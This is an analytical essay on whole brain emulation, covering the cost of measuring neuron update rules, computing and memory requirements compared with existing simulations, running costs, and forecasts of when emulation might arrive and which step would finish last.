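An emulation with approximate update rules might seem like the right person at first and then drift. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation without first rewiring the brain, and so does lack of sleep. An emulation with comparable errors in its chemistry might recognise its family on the first day but remember very little of the following week. Testers would need weeks of simulated life to notice, and would have nothing to compare the emulation with if the original person was dead.

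### What it might cost to measure the update rules

One way to learn the rules is to grow human neurons from stem cells in small wells, stimulate them in a controlled way, fix them after a chosen interval and image their synapses and molecules. Fixing kills the cells, so each well shows only one moment, and researchers would need many wells to reconstruct a single process over time.

The number of measurements needed depends on how many cell types and circumstances matter. Testing 100 cell types with 100 patterns of input, in 10 chemical conditions and at 10 intervals, takes a million measurements. With 1,000 cell types and 1,000 patterns, it takes a hundred million. Nobody knows which number is closer to what an emulation needs.

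A rough budget allows $30 to $100 in materials per measurement and half an hour on a microscope, so that one microscope completes about 17,000 a year. Microscopes cost $200,000 to $500,000 each, and automated systems for growing the cells cost $1 million to $5 million. Finishing in about a year would then require:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-growing systems | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
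| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $100 million |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

The hundredfold uncertainty about the number of measurements matters much more than the price of any instrument. More funding also can't eliminate all the delays, because the neurons take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, and each surprising result may require another batch.

Neurons in a dish lack the brain's normal connections, blood supply and hormones, so even a hundred million measurements might yield rules that fail in a whole brain. But if neurons of the same type follow nearly the same rules in everyone, researchers might have to do most of this work only once. Later emulations could reuse those rules, with corrections for genetic differences between people.

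### Why Stanford's "digital twin" is a different kind of project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced an attempt to model the human brain without scanning its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

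According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes and describe them while two kinds of scanner record their brains in turn. A powerful MRI machine will track changes in blood oxygen and flow to within millimetres. Magnetoencephalography, which picks up the faint magnetic fields of active neurons, will track timing to within milliseconds. The researchers will then test whether the model can predict brain activity in conditions they left out of its training.

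Neither scanner can pick out a single neuron. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and an MRI measurement of that volume would combine their activity into one changing number. The institute hopes that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, will reveal activity in about as much detail as recordings from inside the brain. It presents this as a hypothesis, and the two-neuron example suggests why it will be hard to confirm. If different parameters can produce the same spikes in one neuron, far more combinations can produce the same average over thousands. Checking the hypothesis would require recordings from electrodes inside people's brains.

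A successful model would therefore be a simulation that could predict how a brain responds to a film without containing that brain's neurons, synapses or memories. The term "digital twin" has more than one meaning. In 2025, Stanford researchers used it for an AI model that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*). Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves it for a model of one individual that stays connected to the living brain through new data (quoted in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). Stanford's plan to train one model across many people doesn't obviously fit Zhang's definition.

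The recordings could still help people who build emulations test their work. Stanford intends to share its data, which would give these builders a record of how living human brains respond to the same scenes. They could show those scenes to an emulation, calculate what the scanners would have detected, and check whether the result falls within the normal human range.

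## Computing power, memory and the cost of running the model

Once builders have a wiring diagram and an equation for every neuron, they need a machine that can run them all together. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large simulations. Roadrunner, a leading supercomputer that year, reached 1.7 petaFLOP/s, or 1.7 million billion arithmetic operations a second. Its successor El Capitan reaches about 1.7 exaFLOP/s, making it about a thousand times as fast. Arithmetic is now much less of an obstacle, but memory, communication between chips and running costs could still limit how people use a working emulation.

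### From one synapse to a whole brain

The estimated number of operations per second is the number of neurons and synapses, times the operations each needs per update, times the number of updates per second. The example below uses 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 updates per second, or one every tenth of a millisecond.

In a simple model, each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell, which takes about five operations per update. The current from each synapse rises and fades after a spike, and tracking it takes two variables and four operations.

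- Neurons: 86 billion × 5 × 10,000 = 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 4 × 10,000 = 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

A more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the opening and closing of ion channels. This takes about 70 operations per compartment, or 350 per neuron. Each synapse also weakens or strengthens briefly with repeated use, which takes three variables and eight operations to model.

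- Neurons: 86 billion × 350 × 10,000 = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Each changing value takes four bytes of memory, as does the synapse's basic strength, so each synapse needs 12 bytes in the simple model and 16 in the detailed one.

| | Simple model | Five-compartment model |
|---|---|---|
| Total arithmetic | 6.8 exaFLOP/s | 14 exaFLOP/s |
| Share due to synapses | over 99% | 98% |
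| Memory for synapses | 2.0 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

Increasing the computation for each neuron 70-fold adds only 0.3 exaFLOP/s, because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. Adding detail to the synapses requires far more computing power.

These results agree with the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which puts a human brain at about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes, and a mouse brain at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The detailed model gives the same range for a mouse brain with 100 billion synapses. But the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 500 million synapses, and at that density a whole mouse brain would have more than 200 billion, which would double the computing power and memory required. The number of synapses in a human brain is also uncertain, with estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The highest estimate would require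 about 80 exaFLOP/s and 16 petabytes.

Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories. Adding it might require little extra arithmetic, because most of the changes involved are slow, but it could double the data stored for each synapse. Fitting the model to recordings would take further computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found the amount too variable to estimate. Judging by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating a body and its surroundings would add less than 0.01% to the detailed model's arithmetic.

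### The 2008 estimates against today's machines

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing requirements for each level of biological detail and when a suitable computer would cost a million dollars. The dates below use their adjustments for a billion-dollar project. The earlier date in each pair is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later date on the trend for ordinary computers.

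| Level | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory (petabytes) | Forecast for $1 billion | Has a machine reached this speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 1997–2004 | Yes |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 2008–2023 | Yes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 | 2022–2049 | No |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2033–2068 | No |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2100–2182 | No |

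The cautious forecast for level 4 was close. El Capitan passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024 but has only 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, less than the 8 petabytes in the table. A typical leading supercomputer costs about $600 million.

Two of the roadmap's totals don't match the inputs beside them. Multiplying the inputs for level 4 gives 10¹⁹, close to the 2025 estimate. For level 5, the stated 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond gives 10²¹. This corrected figure is still about 70 times what the five-compartment model requires, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a compartment for every synapse.

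Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that an AI cluster could come close to running the detailed human model. Their example is xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs) when first assembled, with a theoretical speed of over 100 exaFLOP/s. Most of that speed comes from circuits designed to multiply dense grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. Brain models can't make much use of these circuits because their connections are sparse and irregular. The H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 67 trillion operations a second. That gives the cluster 6.7 exaFLOP/s, half of what the detailed model needs.

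### Why memory and communication matter more than arithmetic

The speed at which chips do arithmetic has grown much faster than the speed at which they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of access to memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, over ten years arithmetic speed grows 243-fold, but memory access speed grows only about 10-fold and link speed about 5-fold.

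Brain models suffer badly from this gap. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to fetch 16 bytes, do eight operations, store the result and repeat this 10,000 times a second. A language model can use each number it fetches to process many users' text at once, so it does more arithmetic for each trip to memory. For 170 trillion synapses, the reading alone would come to 27 exabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second and holds 80 gigabytes, so the number of GPUs depends on which limit applies:

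| Limit | H100s if every synapse updates at every step | H100s if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Access to memory | 9 million | 4,000–40,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The second column uses an event-driven method, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating how much its state has changed since the last update. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but if neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs only one update a second instead of 10,000. The range for memory access reflects how much time the chips lose fetching scattered data. If neurons fired several times a second, memory access could again become the tightest limit.

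Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful about event-driven methods. They gave these formulas for the cost of one second of brain activity:

- Regular updates: c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p
- Event-driven updates: (c_U + c_S + c_Q)·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The c terms are the amounts of computation needed to update a neuron, pass on a spike, predict the next spike and keep spikes in a queue. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, a firing rate of once a second and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, both methods update each neuron about 10,000 times a second, so the event-driven method saves no computation.

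These formulas assume that synapses need no computation between spikes. The five-compartment model's synapses keep changing, so updating them only on spikes saves a lot of computation. Its Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need regular updates because their voltages change continuously.

Even if the GPUs have enough memory, they still have to exchange spikes. Each one simulates only part of the brain and can't finish a step until it receives data on which neurons fired elsewhere. One slow chip or crowded link therefore delays the whole simulation.

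### The Fudan simulation

The Fudan model of 86 billion neurons ran more slowly when its neurons were more active. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore describes a very active brain, since recordings from human cortex at rest usually average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. Extending the trend between the two lowest rates suggests that even at one spike a second, the model would have run about 55 times slower than real time.

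The simulation in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used little of its hardware's capacity for arithmetic. Its 14,012 GPUs had a combined peak of 126 petaFLOP/s, or 9 trillion operations a second each. While adding up incoming spikes, each GPU performed only 2 to 5 billion operations a second, less than 0.06% of its peak. Memory limited how many neurons each GPU could hold. The team reduced traffic on the busiest links by up to half by placing strongly connected groups of neurons on the same GPU.

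The simulation left out most of what makes a brain model an emulation:

- **Measured wiring.** The team assigned individual connections at random, guided only by MRI data on blocks of tissue three millimetres across.
- **Most synapses.** The model had 47.8 trillion, or 28% of the number used in the calculations above. Neurons in the cortex received about 1,000 each and those in the cerebellum 100.
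- **Learning and delays.** Synaptic strengths never changed, and spikes arrived without the delays that real axons impose.

The model also used time steps of one millisecond. After one simulated second, its voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with much shorter steps, and the error tended to grow over longer runs. Using ten times as many steps would reduce the error but take much longer to compute. Storing 170 trillion synapses in the same format would require about 50,000 of the same GPUs.

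Even so, the simulation improved on earlier work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier model of the human cerebellum, run on Japan's K computer, that had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A later run simulated a much smaller brain in much more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex, which its scientists and Japanese collaborators ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. GeekWire gives the size as nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron had several compartments.

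*Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. If that is right, the run was at least twice as fast as Fudan's relative to real time, even though it used more complex neurons. But a human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as this simulation, and communication gets harder as a model spreads across more chips.

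Fugaku can perform more than 400 petaFLOP/s, at least 40 times the survey's estimate for running an entire mouse brain in real time. If the run used most of the machine, estimates that count only arithmetic operations are far too low for the hardware an emulation would need.

The researchers built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, not from a connectome. The model simulated the cortex at rest. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the Japanese side, presents it as a way to study how damage from diseases such as Alzheimer's spreads, which is a more modest goal than reproducing a particular mouse.

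### How fast could an emulation run?

If 20,000 H100s shared the five-compartment human model, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons. At full efficiency, a GPU would take about 22 microseconds to update its neurons for one step. Each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, so the emulation could run at most four or five times faster than real time, or about nine times faster with less precise arithmetic. Updating the synapses and exchanging spikes would slow it down.

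Adding GPUs would give each one fewer neurons to update, but would also spread the spikes across more links. At 100 times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a fast network. The GPUs could exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond instead of at every step, as Fudan's did, but updating the neurons alone would still take about 450,000 GPUs at full efficiency.

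Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, could help because they keep memory close to the processors and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its number of synapses would take about 1,300. Neuromorphic computers handle simple neuron models better than Hodgkin-Huxley models.

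### What an hour would cost

At $2 per GPU-hour, an emulation on 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The number of GPUs depends mostly on how many synapses the model keeps and how much it stores about each one. Every row below except the last assumes that synapses update only when spikes arrive.

| Model | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 170 trillion synapses, no long-term plasticity | 34,000 | $68,000 |
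| With long-term plasticity, 32 bytes per synapse | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| With plasticity and less precise numbers, 20 bytes | 43,000 | $85,000 |
| The same, without the weakest half of the synapses | 21,000 | $43,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 80% | 8,500 | $17,000 |
| 1,000 trillion synapses, no long-term plasticity | 200,000 | $400,000 |
| 170 trillion synapses, all updated at every step | 9 million | $18 million |

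The $40,000 figure therefore assumes that builders can store synapses compactly and discard about half of them. Nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain model. Discarding synapses would be especially risky when copying a particular person, because weak synapses may hold some of that person's memories.

Speed affects the price too. If the 20,000 GPUs ran the emulation at five times real time, an hour of its experience would cost $8,000. At 1/65 of real time, Fudan's best speed, it would cost $2.6 million.

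These costs could delay deployment for years after a first success. Running the emulation in real time for four weeks to test whether it learns normally would cost about $27 million, which a large research programme could afford. At 1/65 of that speed, the same test would take five years and cost about $1.7 billion.

The cost would be harder to justify for ordinary work. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour is 200 times as expensive as a professional who charges $200 an hour. If an AI system needed 16 GPUs, the emulation's hardware could run 1,250 copies of it. The first customers would probably need something only an emulation could provide, such as a test of how a drug affects a whole human brain.

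The price should fall as memory gets cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that the memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years, which would close a 200-fold gap in 11 years. The memory of the largest machines has grown more slowly. It rose 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, or tenfold about every seven years, and at that rate the gap would take about 17 years to close. If scanning or interpretation takes decades longer than the hardware, much of the fall in price will have happened before the first emulation runs, and builders might be able to afford many copies at once, a situation called hardware overshoot.

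### Distilling an emulation into a cheaper network

Builders might also cut costs by training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation, a process called distillation. They would run the full model in many situations, record its inputs and activity, and adjust the smaller network until it gave the same responses. They could record every neuron in the emulation, which they can't do in a living brain. They could distill the whole brain or replace one region at a time.

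In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match what the brain can do. That is about 14,000 times less than the five-compartment model needs with regular updates, and 15 H100s could supply it for $30 an hour. But his estimate is for matching the brain's abilities in general, not for reproducing a particular person's memories.

Models can already imitate brief neural responses to some extent. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that learned from 900 minutes of recordings of the mouse visual cortex and could predict the neurons' responses to new films. Adapting it to another mouse required retraining only the parts that handle input and output. Predicting how a person's beliefs and habits will change over years is much harder, because small errors add up.

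A distilled network would probably be only a simulation, so builders would have to keep checking it against the full model in situations that its training didn't cover. Training it to change as a person does over a year might require running the full model through at least a year of experience. At $40,000 an hour, running the full model in real time for a year would cost about $350 million.

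## Estimates of when emulation will arrive and which step will finish last

Suppose that scanning, interpretation and computing each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A forecaster whose specialists in each field all gave 2050 as their best guess might put the chance of emulation by that year at 50%, which is four times too high. The joint chance reaches 50% only when each step has a 79% chance of being ready. If each specialist's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, each step reaches 79% in about 2062.

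The steps are not independent, because the same things can help all of them. If funding over the coming decades is equally likely to be generous, giving each step an 80% chance of success by 2050, or meagre, giving each a 20% chance, then each step has a 50% chance overall. If the steps are otherwise independent, the chance that all three succeed is 51.2% with generous funding and 0.8% with meagre funding, which averages to 26%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%. But if scanning and neuroscience compete for one budget, progress on one slows the other, and the joint chance can fall below the 12.5% expected for fully independent steps.

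### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program that generated 100,000 possible futures. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range that its author finds plausible, works out the result, and repeats this until the results form a distribution. For each future, the program drew

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred near electrophysiology (level 5 on the 2008 roadmap's ladder), which determines the computing power required;
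- the budget for the computer, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely;
- a growth curve for computing power per dollar, which follows historical data and eventually levels off;
- the year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at any point over the following 30 years;
- the time from then until scanning works, about 10 years with a standard deviation of 10;
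- the time from the same start until researchers can turn a scan into a running model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Hardware is ready in the first year when the budget is large enough to buy the necessary computing power. "Neuroscience" here covers everything between the scan and the running model, including the software that traces neurons.

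In one possible future, serious work starts in 2030, scanning is ready in 2042, a project can afford a fast enough computer in 2048, and neuroscience is ready in 2055. In the model, emulation then arrives in 2055, and neuroscience is the last step. Scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so they tend to be early or late together, while computing varies independently of both.

Emulation arrived before 2040 in 2.4% of the successful futures, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. Hardware was the last step to finish in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

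The successful futures exclude the 20% of all futures in which computing power levelled off before it was sufficient and emulation never arrived. If those count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%. The model also rests on the assumptions that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of how likely emulation is to be impossible, and describes the exercise as little more than a combination of his own guesses. He was least sure about neuroscience. Forecasters often look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until they understand the problem.

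His appendices repeat the exercise with different assumptions about computing:

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Futures that never succeed | Last step in successful futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset (Koh and Magee, 2006), levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older dataset (Nordhaus, 2001), levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
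| Steady exponential growth without limit | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None for lack of computing | Usually hardware |

Assuming unlimited growth gives the latest dates because a single growth rate fitted to the whole history of computing is lower than the rate since 2000.

Hardware is the main obstacle in about two-thirds of futures with either dataset, counting those that never get a good enough computer. With the main dataset, 20 of every 100 futures never get one and another 45 get it last, for a total of 65. With the older dataset, 51 never get one and 16 get it last, for a total of 67. Neuroscience finishes last in 28 of every 100 futures with the main dataset and 25 with the older one. The datasets seem to disagree about the usual bottleneck mostly because the percentages leave out failed futures. Long-run computing prospects are worse in the older data, so many late arrivals become failures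 and drop out of the percentages. This also explains how worse hardware prospects can produce an earlier median arrival date.

### What has changed since 2014

Hardware now looks much less likely to finish last. Sandberg took his computing requirements from the 2008 roadmap, whose figure for electrophysiology is about 700 times the 2025 survey's figure for a five-compartment model. If the newer figure is right, many of his scenarios include a wait of well over a decade for computing power that emulation doesn't need.

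He also ignored memory, because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before they had enough processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues found memory to be the tighter limit, but the largest AI clusters already have enough to hold the detailed human model. So memory will probably affect how much an emulation costs more than when it arrives.

Wang and Aimone also see computing as less of an obstacle than before. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024), they write that supercomputers are nearing the ability to simulate a human-sized brain, and ask whether the brain's complexity will now be the bigger challenge. But in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields* (2025), Igarashi writes that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024 because computing performance and measurement data were both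 insufficient.

Scanning looks harder than Sandberg assumed in his model. He limited the budget for the computer but not for the microscopes, so a scan in the model takes about a decade whatever it costs. A ten-year human scan would need at least 1,600 microscopes of a kind nobody has yet demonstrated, or roughly 20,000 electron microscopes. He also assumed that serious work would start between 2014 and 2044, or in 2029 on average. Twelve years of that period have passed without an industrial effort to scan a human brain. If the remaining years are equally likely, the average start moves to 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by six years.

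The biggest change concerns neuroscience, because the State of Brain Emulation Report summary ranks the shortage of experimental data above hardware as a barrier. If current trends continue, Schons expects single-neuron recording of whole brains to be decades away for mice and centuries away for humans, if it is possible at all. Updating the model with this evidence would make neuroscience finish last most often, and scanning would finish last more than 8% of the time. The effect on the median date is less clear, because cheaper computing makes it earlier and the late start makes it later.

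### Schons's dates and costs

The most detailed recent forecast comes from Schons, who drew on conversations with more than 50 researchers. In 2026 he offered these as optimistic estimates:

| Milestone | Date | Cost | If things go less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or fish larva | In 3–8 years | About $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 years later, at 10 times the cost |
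| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20–50 years later, at 10 times the cost |

Schons's range for a human emulation starts in the late 2040s and runs to almost 2100, because all of the error bars extend towards later dates and higher costs. In his 2025 guide, he says the early dates assume generous funding for the intermediate steps and no major setbacks.

The mouse and human dates also depend on first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a fish's. That will be hard, because nobody has built a well-validated emulation of any animal and the schedule leaves little room for delay. If the fly or fish takes eight years, it will be finished in 2034, and Schons's guide puts the mouse in the mid-2030s. The main American programme doesn't expect to have even the infrastructure for a mouse connectome until 2033.

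The mouse and human dates also depend on software that can infer neurons' activity from a scan, a condition that gets less attention. Schons calls this approach speculative and says it might fail entirely. If it did, both dates would have no basis until someone found another method.

Schons's timeline for going from mouse to human is optimistic even by his own reasoning. He estimates that covering the thousandfold difference in scale will take roughly 20 years if costs fall about as fast as they have in computing. Adding 20 years to his mid-2030s date for the mouse gives the mid-2050s. To meet his late-2040s date for humans, costs would have to halve about every 16 months instead of every two years. He notes that DNA sequencing became cheaper even faster than computing, but also that genetic tools for labelling neurons don't transfer from mice to people.

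It is also unclear whether Schons's emulation would learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum essay written with the help of an AI model, broadly accepts his dates but takes them to describe a generic brain with frozen weights. Schons agrees that the first emulations will be generic, but his definition of an emulation includes plasticity. His budget, however, supports the essay's reading. His $100 million estimate for an insect has question marks in place of the cost of additional experiments on changing connections and neuromodulators, so it leaves out the cost of finding out how synapses should change.

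### Can the whole project cost less than the connectome?

Schons budgets tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation, but his figure for the first human connectome alone is about $100 billion.

The two figures differ because they use prices from different dates. For the connectome, he scales up the projected cost of a mouse connectome at current prices for microscopes and storage, which comes to a little over $1 per neuron. The emulation budget is for the late 2040s, when those prices should have fallen. For the cost to drop from $100 billion to between $10 billion and $30 billion over 22 years, prices would have to fall by 5 to 10% a year. That is plausible, because the cost per neuron fell by about 12% a year between the first worm connectome and recent work on fish larvae.

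The $100 billion in this reconciliation already assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading, which nobody has shown for a whole mammalian brain. It also rests on his multiplier of 1,000. Using the ratio of brain volumes instead raises the starting figure to $240 billion, and prices would then have to fall by 9 to 13% a year. The connectome would also use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the experiments and modelling. A total of "tens of billions" is possible if costs keep falling at the historical rate for another two decades, but the higher figure in his error bars, hundreds of billions, seems at least as likely.

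Buying the microscopes is a large part of the first connectome's cost. Schons expects that once a project owns them, each further human connectome will cost tens of billions, even at current prices.

### Other forecasts

Neuroscientists expect emulation much later than Schons does. In a 2024 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, their median dates were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. They expect an emulated worm more than a decade after Schons expects an emulated fly or fish, and they expect 60 years between mouse and human, compared with about 13 in his forecast.

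Part of the gap may come from people forecasting different things. The survey was about long-term memory, so many respondents may have imagined an emulation of a particular individual rather than a generic one. Wording can also have large effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Asking about the same definition in different ways moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The emulation survey's 2125 could be just as sensitive to its wording.

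Igarashi extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell classification, connectomics and recording. He expects a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain in about 2034, a marmoset (a small monkey) brain in about 2044 and a human brain later than that. His dates resemble the optimistic ones from Schons, but he is forecasting simulations, not emulations. The gap of about ten years between the mouse and the marmoset shows how much time an intermediate species could add. If builders had to succeed with a monkey before trying a human, they would have only a few years left to meet a late-2040s date.

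In an article, the Allen Institute also says that human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and that fly and zebrafish emulations could take three to eight years. The article reports on the 2025 survey, which one of the institute's scientists coauthored, so it isn't independent support for the same dates.

| Forecast | What it dates | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main model | Real-time emulation, if it ever arrives | – | 2064 (median) |
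| Schons, optimistic | Generic emulation | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | Generic emulation | 2045–2055 | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Igarashi | Cellular-level simulation | About 2034 | After 2044 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Median of neuroscientists' estimates | About 2065 | About 2125 |

All of these are dates for a first working model, not for deployment.

Work on small animals will provide an early test of these estimates. If researchers have a well-validated fly or fish emulation by 2034, the survey's median estimate for the worm will start to look too pessimistic. If they don't, the optimistic dates for mice and humans will have to move later by at least the length of the delay.

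### Forecasts that have already failed

Forecasts of brain emulation have a poor record. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. In 2009 its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which took up related goals in 2013, had a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Neither project produced a working model of a whole human brain, or even of a whole mouse brain.

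Blue Brain published a model of part of a rat's brain with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the neurons in the whole brain. Schons credits the project with useful tools and data, but says several of its goals proved harder than expected.

The failure fits the view that data are the main obstacle. Only about a cubic millimetre of rodent brain has been mapped, so the builders of larger models have had to guess most of the connections. A faster computer would have let Blue Brain simulate more neurons, but its researchers would still have had to guess how those neurons were connected.

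Schons argues that conditions have improved since 2005, when nobody had a computational model of even a worm. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of fly brains and several prototype models, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than Blue Brain made. But his proposed budget for a mouse emulation, $1 billion, is close to what the Human Brain Project had. That project also paid for many other kinds of research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests taking the upper end of his cost range as seriously as the lower end.

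### If hardware finishes last

The order in which the steps finish affects how much warning people would have, how many emulations could run at first, and whose brains they would copy.

If hardware finishes last, there will be plenty of warning. Builders would already know how to scan and interpret brains but could afford to run only small ones, so anyone could see emulation working in mice years before it was affordable for humans. A human brain needs roughly 1,000 times as much memory as a mouse brain. If the memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every five to seven years, a project that can just afford to emulate a mouse brain will have to wait 15 to 21 years to emulate a human one for the same money.

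The first human emulations would also be scarce. When hardware is the last step to finish in Sandberg's model, each emulation needs a computer costing between $1 million and $1 billion. He adds that a project willing to run its emulation slowly could succeed earlier, since it would need less computing power. The saving may be smaller than he thought, because even a slow emulation has to keep all of its synapses in memory.

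### If scanning finishes last

If scanning is the last step to be ready, the first emulations could be many copies of very few people. The computers and modeling methods would be ready, but each new brain would need years of scanning on thousands of microscopes. Copying an existing emulation would be far easier. Another scan might cost tens of billions of dollars, while storing the 1 to 3 petabyte state of a human model costs $20,000 to $60,000 a month at typical cloud prices.

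If builders had scanned ten people and customers wanted a million emulations, each person would have 100,000 copies on average. An error in one scan, or one person's bad judgement, would affect all of that person's copies. The choice of the first few volunteers would therefore matter much more than if scans were cheap. Outsiders would probably have some warning, since a company can't easily hide a factory with thousands of microscopes.

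### If neuroscience finishes last

If neuroscience is the last step to finish, emulation could arrive suddenly. Scans and computers might be ready for years while the models kept failing, and most people might stop paying attention. Then a research group might find the missing rule for how synapses change, and the models would start to work.

By then, hardware could far exceed what an emulation needs. Sandberg measures this overshoot as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware can run when the first one becomes possible. The number is below 1,000 in at least half of his futures, but it reaches several billion or more in 25% of them and 10¹⁶ or more in 10%. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and he doubts how plausible they are.

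The overshoot would be modest today. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, all of these chips could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of the chips could run 20.

The longer neuroscience took, the more emulations a given budget could run once it finished. Running one emulation on 20,000 H100s would cost $350 million a year, so $1 million would now buy about a day. If that cost fell tenfold every seven years, $1 million would keep about four emulations running for a year in 2048, and about 770 in 2064. A breakthrough at the later date could therefore add a large workforce almost at once. Most of the extra computing power would go into running more copies rather than faster ones, because communication between chips limits the speed of each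 emulation.

Electricity could limit the numbers further. Schons puts a modern graphics processor at about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times what a human brain uses. In some of Sandberg's simulated futures, the first emulation needs more electricity than the world produces. He left the price of energy out of the model, so the largest overshoots are probably too high unless efficiency improves as much as computing power.

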